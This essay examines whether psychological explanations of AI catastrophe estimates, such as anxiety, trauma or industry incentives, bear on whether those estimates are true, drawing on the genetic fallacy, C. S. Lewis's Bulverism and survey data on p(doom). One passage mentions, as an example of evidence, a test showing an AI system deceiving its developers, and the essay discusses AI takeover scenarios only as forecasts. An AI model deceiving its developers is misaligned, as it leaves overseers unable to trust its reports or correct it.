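# Whether Psychological Explanations of AI Doom and Optimism Bear on Their Truth

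## How people explain each other's views on AI catastrophe

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A person's catastrophe estimate is the probability they state for this outcome, which most people call "p(doom)" in conversation. People with high estimates are called doomers and people with low estimates are called optimists, though both labels are loose and many people fall between them.

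Critics often describe doomers as anxious, traumatised or drawn to stories about the end of the world, and optimists as in denial, cheerful by nature or in somebody's pay. These psychological explanations attribute a belief to the believer's temperament, emotions or motives and leave out the believer's reasons. People usually offer them as grounds for doubting an estimate, but it is harder to say whether they justify doubt, and about what exactly.

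### Estimates that nobody can score

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the early doomers, at above 95%. It lists Holden Karnofsky at 50% and Paul Christiano at 46%; both have worked on AI risk for years.

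Well-known people's estimates are not a representative sample, and surveys give lower figures. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to an adapted version of the question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording differed slightly, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), as of March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the probability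 of extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100 at only 5%, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points.

Some of this spread comes from differences in wording. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many experts give no time frame. But LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree under any shared definition and deadline, because they expect different outcomes.

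Normally, we can find out who judges well by scoring their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is human extinction. If the doomers are right, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the result is often weak evidence about who judged better. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Suppose he means 10% and a colleague says 1%. A safe decade had a probability of 90% on his view and 99% on the colleague's, so it would favour the colleague by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

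Extreme estimates are easier to test in principle. A safe decade would favour a forecaster at 5% over one at 95% by 19 to 1, but only if the second forecaster had named that decade. Ben Landau-Taylor notes in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates. Scoring forecasts of smaller harms could partly solve this problem. Harford describes a project, involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Their forecasts for the largest loss were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Within a few years we will know whether the small losses have happened, but how far skill at predicting them carries over to extinction remains a guess.

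Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe, so people deciding whose estimate to believe look at the forecasters instead.

### The explanations people offer

The causes people cite fall roughly into four categories: incentives, group culture, emotions, and dispositions (lasting traits such as anxiety or cheerfulness). A single explanation often combines two of them.

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, the best-known example, is mostly about incentives despite its title. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and prominent teacher of the subject, wrote it as a letter for the Halloween 2024 issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He asks why well-informed people warn of human extinction, and his answer is mostly money and influence. In his account, companies that train large models want governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. Entrepreneurs hint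 that their product could destroy the world because investors will conclude that it must be worth a lot. Alarm also brings cheap publicity, lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, and creates a market for firms that help others comply with new rules. Ng turns to psychology only near the end. He has seen people make mild warnings, receive praise and attention, become more alarmist, and then keep going because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

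The commercial incentives in Ng's letter mainly explain what people say, since a company can talk up danger to hinder a rival without believing it. Praise and the desire to stay consistent could change what people think. Ng gives no names or figures, and he concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess. He also writes that arguments on the substance should carry the most weight.

Other writers look to group culture. Sigal Samuel reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Vox in 2025 under the headline *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. By a worldview she means assumptions, ways of reading evidence, and values so closely connected that a reader accepts or rejects them all together, as one sees either the duck or the rabbit in the optical illusion. The article is less one-sided than its headline,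 because Samuel says the same of the opposing camp, which holds that AI is a normal technology like electricity. She recommends breaking both worldviews into their parts and examining those.

Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War, Western societies have had a steady appetite for stories in which technology destroys civilisation: first bombers, then radioactive fallout, overpopulation, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. Each time, he says, some intellectuals come to believe that the end is near, partly because of their arguments and partly because of ideology and psychological pressure, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. His argument combines a psychological claim about this appetite with a record of failed predictions. The record would count against the next such prediction regardless of anyone's psychology, although if an earlier prediction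 had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation.

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) comes closest to counting how often people in the debate argue this way. The researchers took transcripts of 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, up to April 2025. Two language models independently reduced what the guests said about AI to chains of reasoning, each made up of premises, a conclusion and the links between them, and a third model reconciled their output. The models labelled every premise as a claim of fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement, and marked whether the speaker had stated it or left it unsaid. The researchers then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point of conflict in each pair.

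A supplementary catalogue sorts roughly two hundred chains about extinction by the mechanism they describe, and a handful of those mechanisms explain other people's beliefs. One speaker attributed talk of extinction to status anxiety, saying that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest person in the room and feel threatened by a cleverer machine. Two speakers said that a century of robot-takeover fiction had conditioned people to expect a takeover. One compared doom to a new religion, saying that its adherents make up a mechanism when asked for one. This last charge is partly that doomers lack reasons, and a doomer could answer it by providing a mechanism.

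Six speakers also explained optimism psychologically, saying that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. They said that people do not feel the danger in their gut, that no past catastrophe has taught them caution, and that researchers look away or censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. Together, the two kinds of explanation make up only a few of the roughly two hundred chains. They are probably more common elsewhere, since a guest on a friendly three-hour interview has less reason to psychoanalyse opponents than someone arguing online.

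There is less evidence for the charge that optimists are paid to be optimistic. Across all the AI risks in the sample, Truong and colleagues found that technology executives' odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about a third lower than academics', a marginally significant difference. The executives were no more likely to be optimistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% in interviews, well above the median AI researcher's 5%. All three have continued to build AI. If a financial stake in AI pushed stated estimates down, one would not expect such high figures from them. Ng's claim in his letter that alarm is good for business could explain these figures. But then a stake in the industry can explain either a high estimate or a low one, so knowing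 that someone has such a stake does not tell us which way to correct their estimate.

In conversation, people often attribute views on AI catastrophe to personality. They do so less often in print. Some attribute belief in doom to an anxious temperament. A writer using the name Valentine has attributed it to past trauma, though that explanation is more about emotion than personality. Researchers have begun to measure whether personality traits correlate with estimates of the risk.

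People may instead disagree about AI catastrophe because they have read different things. Field surveyed AI experts and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that differences in exposure account for part of the disagreement. But what people choose to read may also depend on their temperament.

### Reasons and causes

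A person's reasons for a belief are the considerations she thinks support it. In the interviews, LeCun's reasons are that AI will improve gradually, that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safer step by step, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy's reasons are that nobody can control a superintelligence and that a single failure could be final. Truong and colleagues trace their disagreement to whether designers can control an advanced AI. They also compared 26 optimistic conclusions about extinction with 43 pessimistic ones. The root of the disagreement was most often a causal claim (37% of the disagreeing pairs) or a forecast (27%), and almost never a moral judgement (1%).

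The causes of a belief are whatever brought it about. They can include reasons, and in the good case they are mainly reasons, as when someone believes a bridge is unsafe because she saw the crack. Moods, salaries, friends and childhoods can also be causes, though the believer wouldn't cite them in support. Truong and colleagues distinguish reasons from causes. They map the arguments that people express, assume only that a speaker is trying to be coherent, and make no claim about why people came to reason as they do. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the psychological explanations. Two guests may sincerely disagree about whether engineers can control an AI, and temperament may still have determined which answer each of them found convincing.

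It also matters at what stage a psychological cause affected someone's view. Suppose an engineer who has been anxious since childhood puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30%. Her anxiety may have led her to read about AI risk, and the arguments then persuaded her on their merits. It may have made her give the frightening arguments more weight than they deserve. Or it may have produced the estimate by itself, and she found arguments for it afterwards. Her brother would say "she thinks that because she's anxious" in all three cases.

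Philosophers also distinguish first-order evidence from higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears on the question itself. If a test shows that an AI system deceives its developers, that is first-order evidence about catastrophe, and so is a demonstration that some method of control works. Higher-order evidence bears on how well somebody has judged the first-order evidence. If an accountant learns that she had a fever when she added up a column of figures, she has good reason to check the total, even though she has learnt nothing new about the figures. Field's finding about experts who have not met the main safety arguments is higher-order evidence about their estimates. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, told the BBC that a figure of 10% was not unreasonable and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hinton's second point is higher-order evidence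 about the 10% figure.

Psychological explanations, if they are evidence of anything, seem to be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a person's reasoning is. An engineer's childhood, for example, may affect how well the engineer judges an AI's danger, but it does not make the AI any more or less dangerous.

### Three questions in one

"You only believe that because you're anxious" can mean at least three things, and whoever says it may be right about one and wrong about the others.

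It can mean that the estimate is false. This is a claim about AI, and the anxious engineer's 30% could be exactly right however she came by it. (What makes a probability right is a puzzle of its own; it is enough here that the evidence might support 30% better than it supports 3%.)

It can mean that the estimate is unjustified, that is, that she has no good grounds for it. This is a claim about her and her evidence, and it does not settle whether the estimate is true, since a lucky guess can be right and a careful forecaster with misleading data can be wrong. The speaker who blamed status anxiety made this kind of charge in concluding that talk of extinction reflects that anxiety rather than an objective assessment of the risk.

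A psychological explanation can also mean that other people should rely less on someone's estimate, even though her own grounds for it may be good. If a company's spokesman has a commercial interest in sounding alarmed, a listener has reason to discount what he says. He may privately hold the same view on excellent evidence, but he might have said it without that evidence. Most of Ng's incentives work this way. The distinction matters most to someone who cannot follow the technical arguments and has to decide how much to rely on a stranger's estimate.

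## The genetic fallacy: what the origin of a belief can and cannot show

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is true or false merely from how it arose ("genetic" here means relating to origin). People often raise this objection when someone dismisses an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as the product of an anxious mind. The objection is right about some psychological explanations and wrong about others, because the origin of a belief is sometimes good evidence about whether it is true.

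One of the oldest examples comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, whom Amia Srinivasan discusses in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019). Xenophanes observed that people imagine gods with human bodies and clothes, and he thought that horses and cattle, if they could paint, would paint gods that looked like themselves. This makes the Greek gods look like a product of human vanity, but gods who resemble humans could still exist. Srinivasan defines the genetic fallacy as the mistake of supposing that there is a general entailment from a belief's origin to its truth or falsity. The word "general" leaves room for exceptions, such as a belief you got from an all-knowing being who never lies, which would have to be true.

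### History of the term

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for the term "genetic fallacy," which they used in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Mortimer Adler had already complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review. Cohen and Nagel were thinking of history more than psychology, and they described two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as philosophers did when they worked out how the first humans "must have" invented language or government. The other is to give the history of a science or institution instead of analyzing its logical structure.

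The modern version owes more to Hans Reichenbach, who distinguished the context of discovery, or how someone came to think of a claim, from the context of justification, or how well the evidence supports it. According to Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Reichenbach introduced these terms in 1938, although the idea is much older. A standard illustration is the chemist Kekulé, whose story Elliott Sober retells in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, a chapter of his philosophy of biology textbook. Gazing at a fire after a day's work on the structure of benzene, Kekulé saw two whirling snakes seize each other's tails and thought that the molecule might be a ring. The vision explains how he got the idea, but his reasons for believing it came from later experiments, which would have supported a ring just as well if he had found the idea in a book.

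Reichenbach seems to have had a political motive for separating how a theory is discovered from how it is justified. He wrote his book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, when the Nazis were condemning theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". If a theory's justification doesn't depend on who thought of it, that origin is no reason to reject it. Srinivasan points out that, by the same principle, this history has no philosophical interest.

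Textbooks disagree about what the genetic fallacy is. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some count any judgement of a belief by its origin as fallacious, while others count only attempts to discredit a belief this way. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, argues that drawing conclusions about a belief's justification from its origin is a mistake only when the facts about its origin are irrelevant. But he concedes that whether they are relevant is often what people are arguing about.

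### An anxious person who is right

Here is the bad argument in its simplest form: "She estimates 60% because she is anxious; therefore the estimate is wrong."

Concluding that a forecast about AI is mistaken because it came from anxiety is deductively invalid, since the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a woman who worries about everything buys a house by a river and, without looking anything up, puts the chance of a flood in the next ten years at 60%. A hydrologist independently studies a century of river levels and also arrives at 60%. The woman's estimate came from anxiety, but it is as accurate as the available evidence allows.

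A critic could repair the argument by adding the premise that estimates produced by anxiety are always wrong. The argument would then be valid, but few people would accept that premise. A more plausible premise is that such estimates are usually too high, but the critic would need to support it with evidence of how anxious people's estimates compare with the facts.

People make the same mistake in a speaker's favour. Klement imagines a politician who supports gun control even though it costs her campaign contributions. We might admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to infer that she is right about guns. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a large salary to warn about AI shows that he is sincere, but he may still be mistaken.

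### When the origin is evidence

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky calls it very strange to think that a belief's origins never matter, and asks what could determine how reliable a belief is, if not its causes. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, we trust it because we understand how its program searches through possible continuations, even though we could not do that search ourselves. In his view, only a systematically reliable process can make a probability rational. If so, asking how somebody arrived at 60% is a good way to start finding out whether to believe it.

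Klement describes the kinds of case where this succeeds. If the cat's being on the mat helped to cause your belief that it is there, then your belief is true. Usually we know only that a reliable process, such as good eyesight at a few feet in daylight, produced a belief, and we can infer that the belief is probably true. A belief may also come from another fact that makes it likely, as when you think a shop is shut because its lights are off. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows a similar example from Larry Wright, in which a clunking sound both causes and justifies a driver's belief that his car needs servicing.

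It is easier to show from a belief's origin that it is unjustified than that it is false. A magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Tracing a belief to the toy may show that the believer has no justification, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. Klement argues that a belief's origin gives such a reason only if the process that produced it is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. He mentions teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. He classes wishful thinking with the eight ball, as unreliable but not anti-reliable. Fearful thinking presumably belongs there too, unless someone can show that fears are mostly false.

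Sober seems to think that origins can show more than this. He agrees that we can't deduce whether a belief is true from how someone came to hold it. But he thinks we can still infer something about its truth, because a good inference may be merely probable. Suppose he draws one of a hundred numbered slips from an urn, gets 78, and concludes that exactly 78 people are in his classroom. He is probably wrong, and we can tell this from how he got the number. His colleague Rebos carefully counts her own class, gets 104, and is probably right. Sober explains the difference by saying that the number of people in the room influenced Rebos's belief but not his.

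A belief drawn from the urn is probably false, unlike one taken from the eight ball, because a classroom could hold any of dozens of different numbers of people, whereas a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. So 78 was unlikely to be correct before Sober drew the slip, and just as unlikely afterwards. If a caretaker had already counted 78 people, drawing the slip would not have cast any doubt on the count. A process that is independent of the facts does not change the probability of a claim. Sober's claim that independence shows a belief to be implausible is therefore true only of beliefs that were implausible to begin with.

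Likewise, if anxiety alone produced the 60% figure, the evidence probably doesn't support exactly 60%, because it could support so many other figures. It doesn't follow that the risk is much lower than 60%, which is what critics of doomers usually want to conclude. A listener who learns that the number came from anxiety alone should return to whatever estimate she had reason to believe before she heard it, which might be 2% or 70%.

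If anxious people were known to overestimate risk, we could correct their estimates downwards, as we would correct a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy. But we find a scale's error by weighing something of known weight, and nobody knows the true probability of AI catastrophe. Any correction would therefore have to rest on how anxious people judge other risks.

### From the existence of a belief to its truth

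We often don't know what caused a belief, even one of our own, and have to guess. Klement is most interested in arguments that use such a guess as evidence. In his example, he feels sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics but can't remember where he learnt this. He knows that he doesn't form beliefs of this kind at random. The best explanation of his confidence is that he read the news somewhere reliable, so the belief is probably true. This argument starts only from the fact that he holds the belief. Klement calls it self-referential abduction, where abduction is the usual name for inferring the best explanation. A mathematician reasons similarly when she finishes a long proof of a surprising theorem and reassures herself that she would not have found it convincing unless it were sound.

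New information can easily undermine these arguments. A man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store is probably going to buy something, but probably not if he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Similarly, the mathematician's conviction is much weaker evidence if she finished the proof exhausted and under pressure to publish. A rival explanation of the belief also defeats the argument if it is better than the original. For example, some people infer that there are objective moral truths from how widely people share moral intuitions. A critic may reply that culture or natural selection explains the agreement better. Klement points out that this reply can look just like the genetic fallacy without being fallacious. The critic has refuted an argument for the belief, and makes a mistake only if he goes on to conclude that the belief is false.

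Arguments about AI often start from what people believe. A doomer may point out that many of the people who build AI take extinction seriously, and say the best explanation is that they have recognised a real danger. A critic who replies that status anxiety or a century of robot films explains their fear better is making a relevant point, because if he is right, their fear is not evidence of danger. Optimists can likewise point out that most AI researchers give low estimates of the risk, and say that perhaps the best explanation is that people who know the technology can see that engineers will be able to control it. Field's finding that many experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety suggests a rival explanation.

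The rival explanation must be more than possible, though. Most people in the field have presumably seen robot films, so the films cannot explain why Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree so much. A psychological explanation of either man's belief is relevant only when somebody has used that belief as evidence, and it does not answer an argument about how AI systems behave.

### When other evidence makes the origin irrelevant

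The philosopher Maarten Boudry would prefer to drop the concept of the genetic fallacy. His *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2021, starts with a bad argument from origins. The tobacco industry opposed public smoking bans in Western countries by pointing out that Nazi Germany was the first country to introduce one. The argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Similarly, if you have the proof that there is no largest prime number, it makes no difference whether you were drunk when you learnt it.

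Boudry thinks that a belief's history is irrelevant only if one has a rock-solid independent justification for it, and most beliefs do not come with a proof. One of his examples is a séance with a Ouija board, where a glass moves from letter to letter, spelling out messages, while the participants insist that they aren't pushing it. Scientists explain this by tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. The dead could still be moving the glass, but the participants have lost their reason for thinking so. In another example, a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone. If you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA might be listening. Such arguments are never deductively valid, but Boudry sees nothing wrong with their form, and he thinks deduction doesn't get anyone very far in real life.

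Boudry's examples come from the two extremes of strength of evidence. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and the séance provides no evidence of ghosts once we understand how the glass moves. The wiretapping claim is weak partly because the CIA taps few people's phones. If the friend were a foreign diplomat, some of the suspicion would still be reasonable after the diagnosis. AI catastrophe falls between the extremes, because there are arguments and experiments anyone can examine but nothing close to a proof. An estimate's origin therefore matters to the extent that the estimate goes beyond evidence other people can check.

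Yudkowsky comes to a similar view. He distinguishes the original cause of a belief from its present justification, which is everything now known for and against it. With enough clear evidence, the original cause stops mattering. We would be just as sure of benzene's ring structure if a fraudulent spiritualist had suggested it. Without such evidence, he advises paying attention to where ideas come from. He also recommends distrusting people with suspect motives if they cannot offer arguments independent of their own authority. He calls this legitimate use of origins the "genetic heuristic", a name he takes from Hal Finney.

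He also thinks that people have a special reason to worry about the origins of their beliefs, because we change our minds less often than we suppose. Once an idea is in our heads, we tend to find support for it everywhere. Someone who first came to fear AI during a bad year in her life, or who first dismissed the danger while working for an AI company, should therefore look at the arguments afresh, even if they still seem convincing. Neither should simply switch to the opposite view, since a belief with a bad origin can still happen to be true.

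It also matters what the critic concludes from the origin. Freud traced the belief that all good is finally rewarded to a need for protection left over from childhood. According to Ward, he concluded that people are not justified in holding this belief. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, says it is a fallacy to draw a different conclusion, that a patient's reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she came to believe out of a need for a strong father figure. If the patient has given an argument, Freud has to find the fault in it. But if she has only her conviction, its origin may be the best evidence available about whether it is justified.

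### Attacking a person and attacking an origin

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim, and textbooks disagree about how it relates to the genetic fallacy. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1953) classifies the genetic fallacy as a kind of ad hominem. The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* classifies ad hominem as a kind of genetic fallacy, and Affordable Learning Georgia's *Logical Fallacies* treats the two as the same fallacy. Some remarks fit both descriptions. In an example from LibreTexts, a president who dismisses a senator's criticism as "politically motivated" attacks both the senator's character and the origin of the complaint.

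But the two arguments have different targets. "Ignore his argument about AI, because he has a conviction for fraud" is aimed at the speaker, and the fraud need not have anything to do with how he reached his view. "The idea of machines turning on their makers comes from science fiction" is aimed at the idea's origin and doesn't mention a speaker. One way to tell them apart is to imagine someone else making the same claim. If an honest colleague took over the fraudster's argument, the objection about fraud would no longer apply, whereas the objection about science fiction would apply to anyone who held the idea.

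"She only thinks that because she's anxious" combines an ad hominem argument with a genetic one, because it mentions a trait of the person and claims that this trait produced her belief. Ad hominem arguments, like genetic ones, are sometimes reasonable. A fraud conviction is a reason to doubt a witness's word, but not a reason to reject an argument that one can check.

### Three estimates of the risk from AI

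Suppose an anxious researcher publishes a paper arguing that the chance of AI catastrophe is 60%. She states her premises, cites experiments and shows how she gets from them to the figure. A reader who can follow the paper can assess it and point out any mistakes without knowing about her anxiety. LibreTexts describes a senator who got the idea for new district boundaries from a dream. Someone who rejects the reasons she gives for them because of the dream commits the genetic fallacy, since he could have examined those reasons instead.

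The researcher's anxiety could still matter in parts of the paper. To argue for a probability, she will probably have to judge at some point that something is, say, 80% likely without being able to say exactly why, and her temperament may affect that judgement. She may also have left out evidence on the other side. A reader who knows that she is anxious has some reason to check these parts more carefully and to look for replies by her critics, but no reason to skip the paper.

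Now suppose she tells an interviewer "60%" and gives no reasons. With no argument to examine, the listener can only reason from the fact that she believes it, as Klement does with the Olympics, and assume that researchers form such beliefs reliably. Queloz discusses practices whose authority depends on how they arose, such as a decision that is legitimate because a democratic procedure produced it. Evidence that officials rigged the vote undermines the decision's authority. An expert's bare number is similar, because listeners trust it because of how they think she arrived at it. Its origin is therefore highly relevant, and if anxiety alone produced the number, the listener should not change his own estimate.

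But her being anxious doesn't show that anxiety alone produced her number. As with the anxious engineer, it may only have led her to the research, in which case "60%" sums up a lot of evidence she didn't have time to explain.

Finally, suppose an optimist in sales at an AI company says the risk is below 1%, a figure he took from his employer's talking points. The origin matters even more here, because he has not judged the evidence at all. If fifty of his colleagues repeat the figure, the listener still has only one estimate, and how much trust it deserves depends on how the company arrived at it. If its safety researchers derived the figure from tests and the communications staff copied it, it deserves as much trust as those researchers do. If the communications staff chose it to reassure customers, they would have chosen the same figure whatever the tests showed, so it is no better evidence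 than the slip from Sober's urn. The risk might still be below 1%, but the listener would have to learn that from another source.

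## Bulverism: explaining an error before showing it

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. A Bulverist need not commit the genetic fallacy, because he assumes the belief is false before he looks at its origin.

### Lewis's essay

According to Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings* (2008), the essay first appeared in the magazine *Time and Tide* on 29 March 1941. Lewis revised it for a talk to the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1944, and the club's journal printed the new version that June. The website Fish Eaters reproduces this version, whose last part survives only as notes by the club's secretary.

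Lewis was answering followers of Freud and Marx. He says that if a hundred people thought Elizabeth I was a great queen, a Freudian would reply that they all had mother-complexes. If they thought freedom was a good thing, a Marxist would reply that their class had grown rich from it. Lewis asks both critics whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue.

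If every thought is tainted, and the taint makes thoughts untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too, and the critics have undermined their own argument. If the taint doesn't make a thought untrue, it doesn't refute other people's beliefs. The critics can only say that some thoughts are tainted and others aren't, which Lewis thinks every sane person has always believed. They must then explain how to identify the tainted ones. They can't just pick out the beliefs that suit the thinker's wishes, because no universe could contradict everyone's wishes all the time, so some of those beliefs must be true.

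Lewis's main example is a bank balance. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money, and you wonder whether this is wishful thinking. You can find out only by working through the sum yourself, not by studying his psychology. His psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong. You may then ask what made him so bad at arithmetic, and a hidden wish may turn out to be the answer. Lewis's rule is therefore that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why they made the error.

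Bulverism is named after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary figure whose biography Lewis promised to write one day. At the age of five, Ezekiel heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." His father was right, and anyone could have checked with a ruler, but Ezekiel realised from her reply that one can win arguments without refuting anybody.

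Lewis's objection that critics undermine their own reasoning works only against claims about thought in general. A critic who says that anxiety produced one researcher's estimate makes no such claim. Lewis also held that a belief is worthless if causes other than reasons fully account for it, and he went on to argue that human reason must come from something beyond nature. One can accept his rule that critics must show an error before explaining it without accepting these stronger claims.

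### Begging the question

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60%, and two optimists respond. The first says her estimate must be wrong because she is anxious, which is the genetic fallacy. The second takes for granted that the risk is tiny and writes an article about why clever people believe otherwise. His reasoning from there may be good. If the risk is tiny, she has made a mistake, and anxiety could well be the best explanation of it. But he begs the question by assuming the very thing in dispute.

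Suppose two men say that a woman expects an AI catastrophe because she is anxious. The first treats her anxiety as evidence that she is wrong. The second assumes she is wrong and uses her anxiety to explain the error. If asked how he knows she is wrong, the second man has to give an argument about AI or admit that he has none. Evidence about how anxious people judge risks could repair the first man's case, but the second man needs evidence that the risk is low.

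So the same article can be bulverism from one writer and legitimate from another, and a reader who sees only the diagnosis often can't tell which it is. By Lewis's standard, someone who has already argued carefully that the risk is small may speculate about why others disagree. Andrew Ng's letter about the motives behind talk of extinction, for instance, can be called bulverism only if he hasn't made the case against extinction risk elsewhere.

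### Valentine's trauma hypothesis

Most psychological remarks about doomers are too short to analyse, but Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) is an exception. Writing in mid-2025, he asked members of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk for about two decades, to stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still felt basically the same at the start of 2028. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level.

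Valentine's parents used to say that every generation had its terror about the end of the world. When they were young, people told them the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world and turn plausible concerns into existential ones. Valentine suspects that something similar is happening with AI. The talk of doom strikes him as an emotional Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever.

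The mechanism he proposes starts in infancy. A baby whom nobody holds is in pain before it has any idea of a mother, time or lasting objects. It can't think of the pain as something that happened to it, so the pain becomes part of how the world looks. Something like that infant survives in the adult and still wants to be held. It can "cry" only by making the world look horrifying and using the adult's intelligence to convey the horror to others. When people with the same injury get together, they agree about how terrifying everything is. Their agreement feels a bit like an answer to the cry, but it comforts nobody, so the crying grows louder.

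Valentine's evidence is the desperate tone he hears in people who worry about AI, and his memory of parties in the 2010s where the conversation kept drifting to subjects such as infinite torture. He cites no study of trauma among them. He concedes that the case for worrying about AI has sound logic and that the concern is real, and he had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He isn't sure that his mechanism is at work at all, and he accepts that people confident in their view of AI may sensibly ignore it as a distraction that is hard to falsify. In the comments he guesses that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated".

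Valentine does object when people respond to the emotional problem, as they often do, by saying that the danger from AI is real. He agrees that it is, but thinks this doesn't solve the emotional problem. He told one commenter that a person trapped in a burning building can still have a panic attack, and that proving the building is on fire doesn't make the panic any less of a handicap.

### The charge of bulverism

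One commenter agreed with parts of the post but found the trauma theory "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine had to look the word up. So did another reader, who then wrote out the charge as an argument, roughly as follows:

1. A group argues that an AI takeover by 2030 is plausible.
2. A critic assumes that the group must be wrong because its members have suffered trauma.
3. The critic concludes that the argument is flawed, and that the group can't judge it because of the trauma.

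This reader pointed out that people outside LessWrong also expect an AI catastrophe, and that trauma among LessWrong's members can't make those people's arguments false. The reader added that telling people not to trust their own perception comes close to gaslighting, even when it is well meant.

As written, the second step is closer to the genetic fallacy than to bulverism, because it offers the trauma as the reason the group is wrong. Neither label quite fits the post, since Valentine doesn't say that the danger is unreal. But the commenter was partly right, because Valentine assumes that the fear is exaggerated. He writes that AI doom is probably not as dire as it always seems, without showing where any argument for doom overstates the risk. The trauma theory then explains an excess of fear that nobody has yet shown to exist.

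The last part of the third step is more problematic. Valentine asked readers to compare a world that is heading for AI catastrophe with a world in which frightened people project their terror onto AI. He said that hardly any argument for doom, however sound, could show them which world they were in. A commenter replied that both could be true, since people may be terrified or calm whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and that terror is therefore something to correct for when judging the danger. Another pointed out that strong arguments should still count as some evidence unless the distortion is overwhelming. Both replies seem right. Even if fear did make a whole community unable to weigh the arguments, people outside it could still do so.

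Valentine said he did not want a theory that makes anyone who disagrees automatically wrong. He hoped both sides could agree in advance on signs that would show whether he was roughly right or simply wrong, and then look for them in January 2028. In effect, he was trying to follow Lewis's rule by putting off the diagnosis until an error had been shown.

### What January 2028 can show

Valentine chose the date because of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. He thought everyone would know by January 2028 how much of this had come true.

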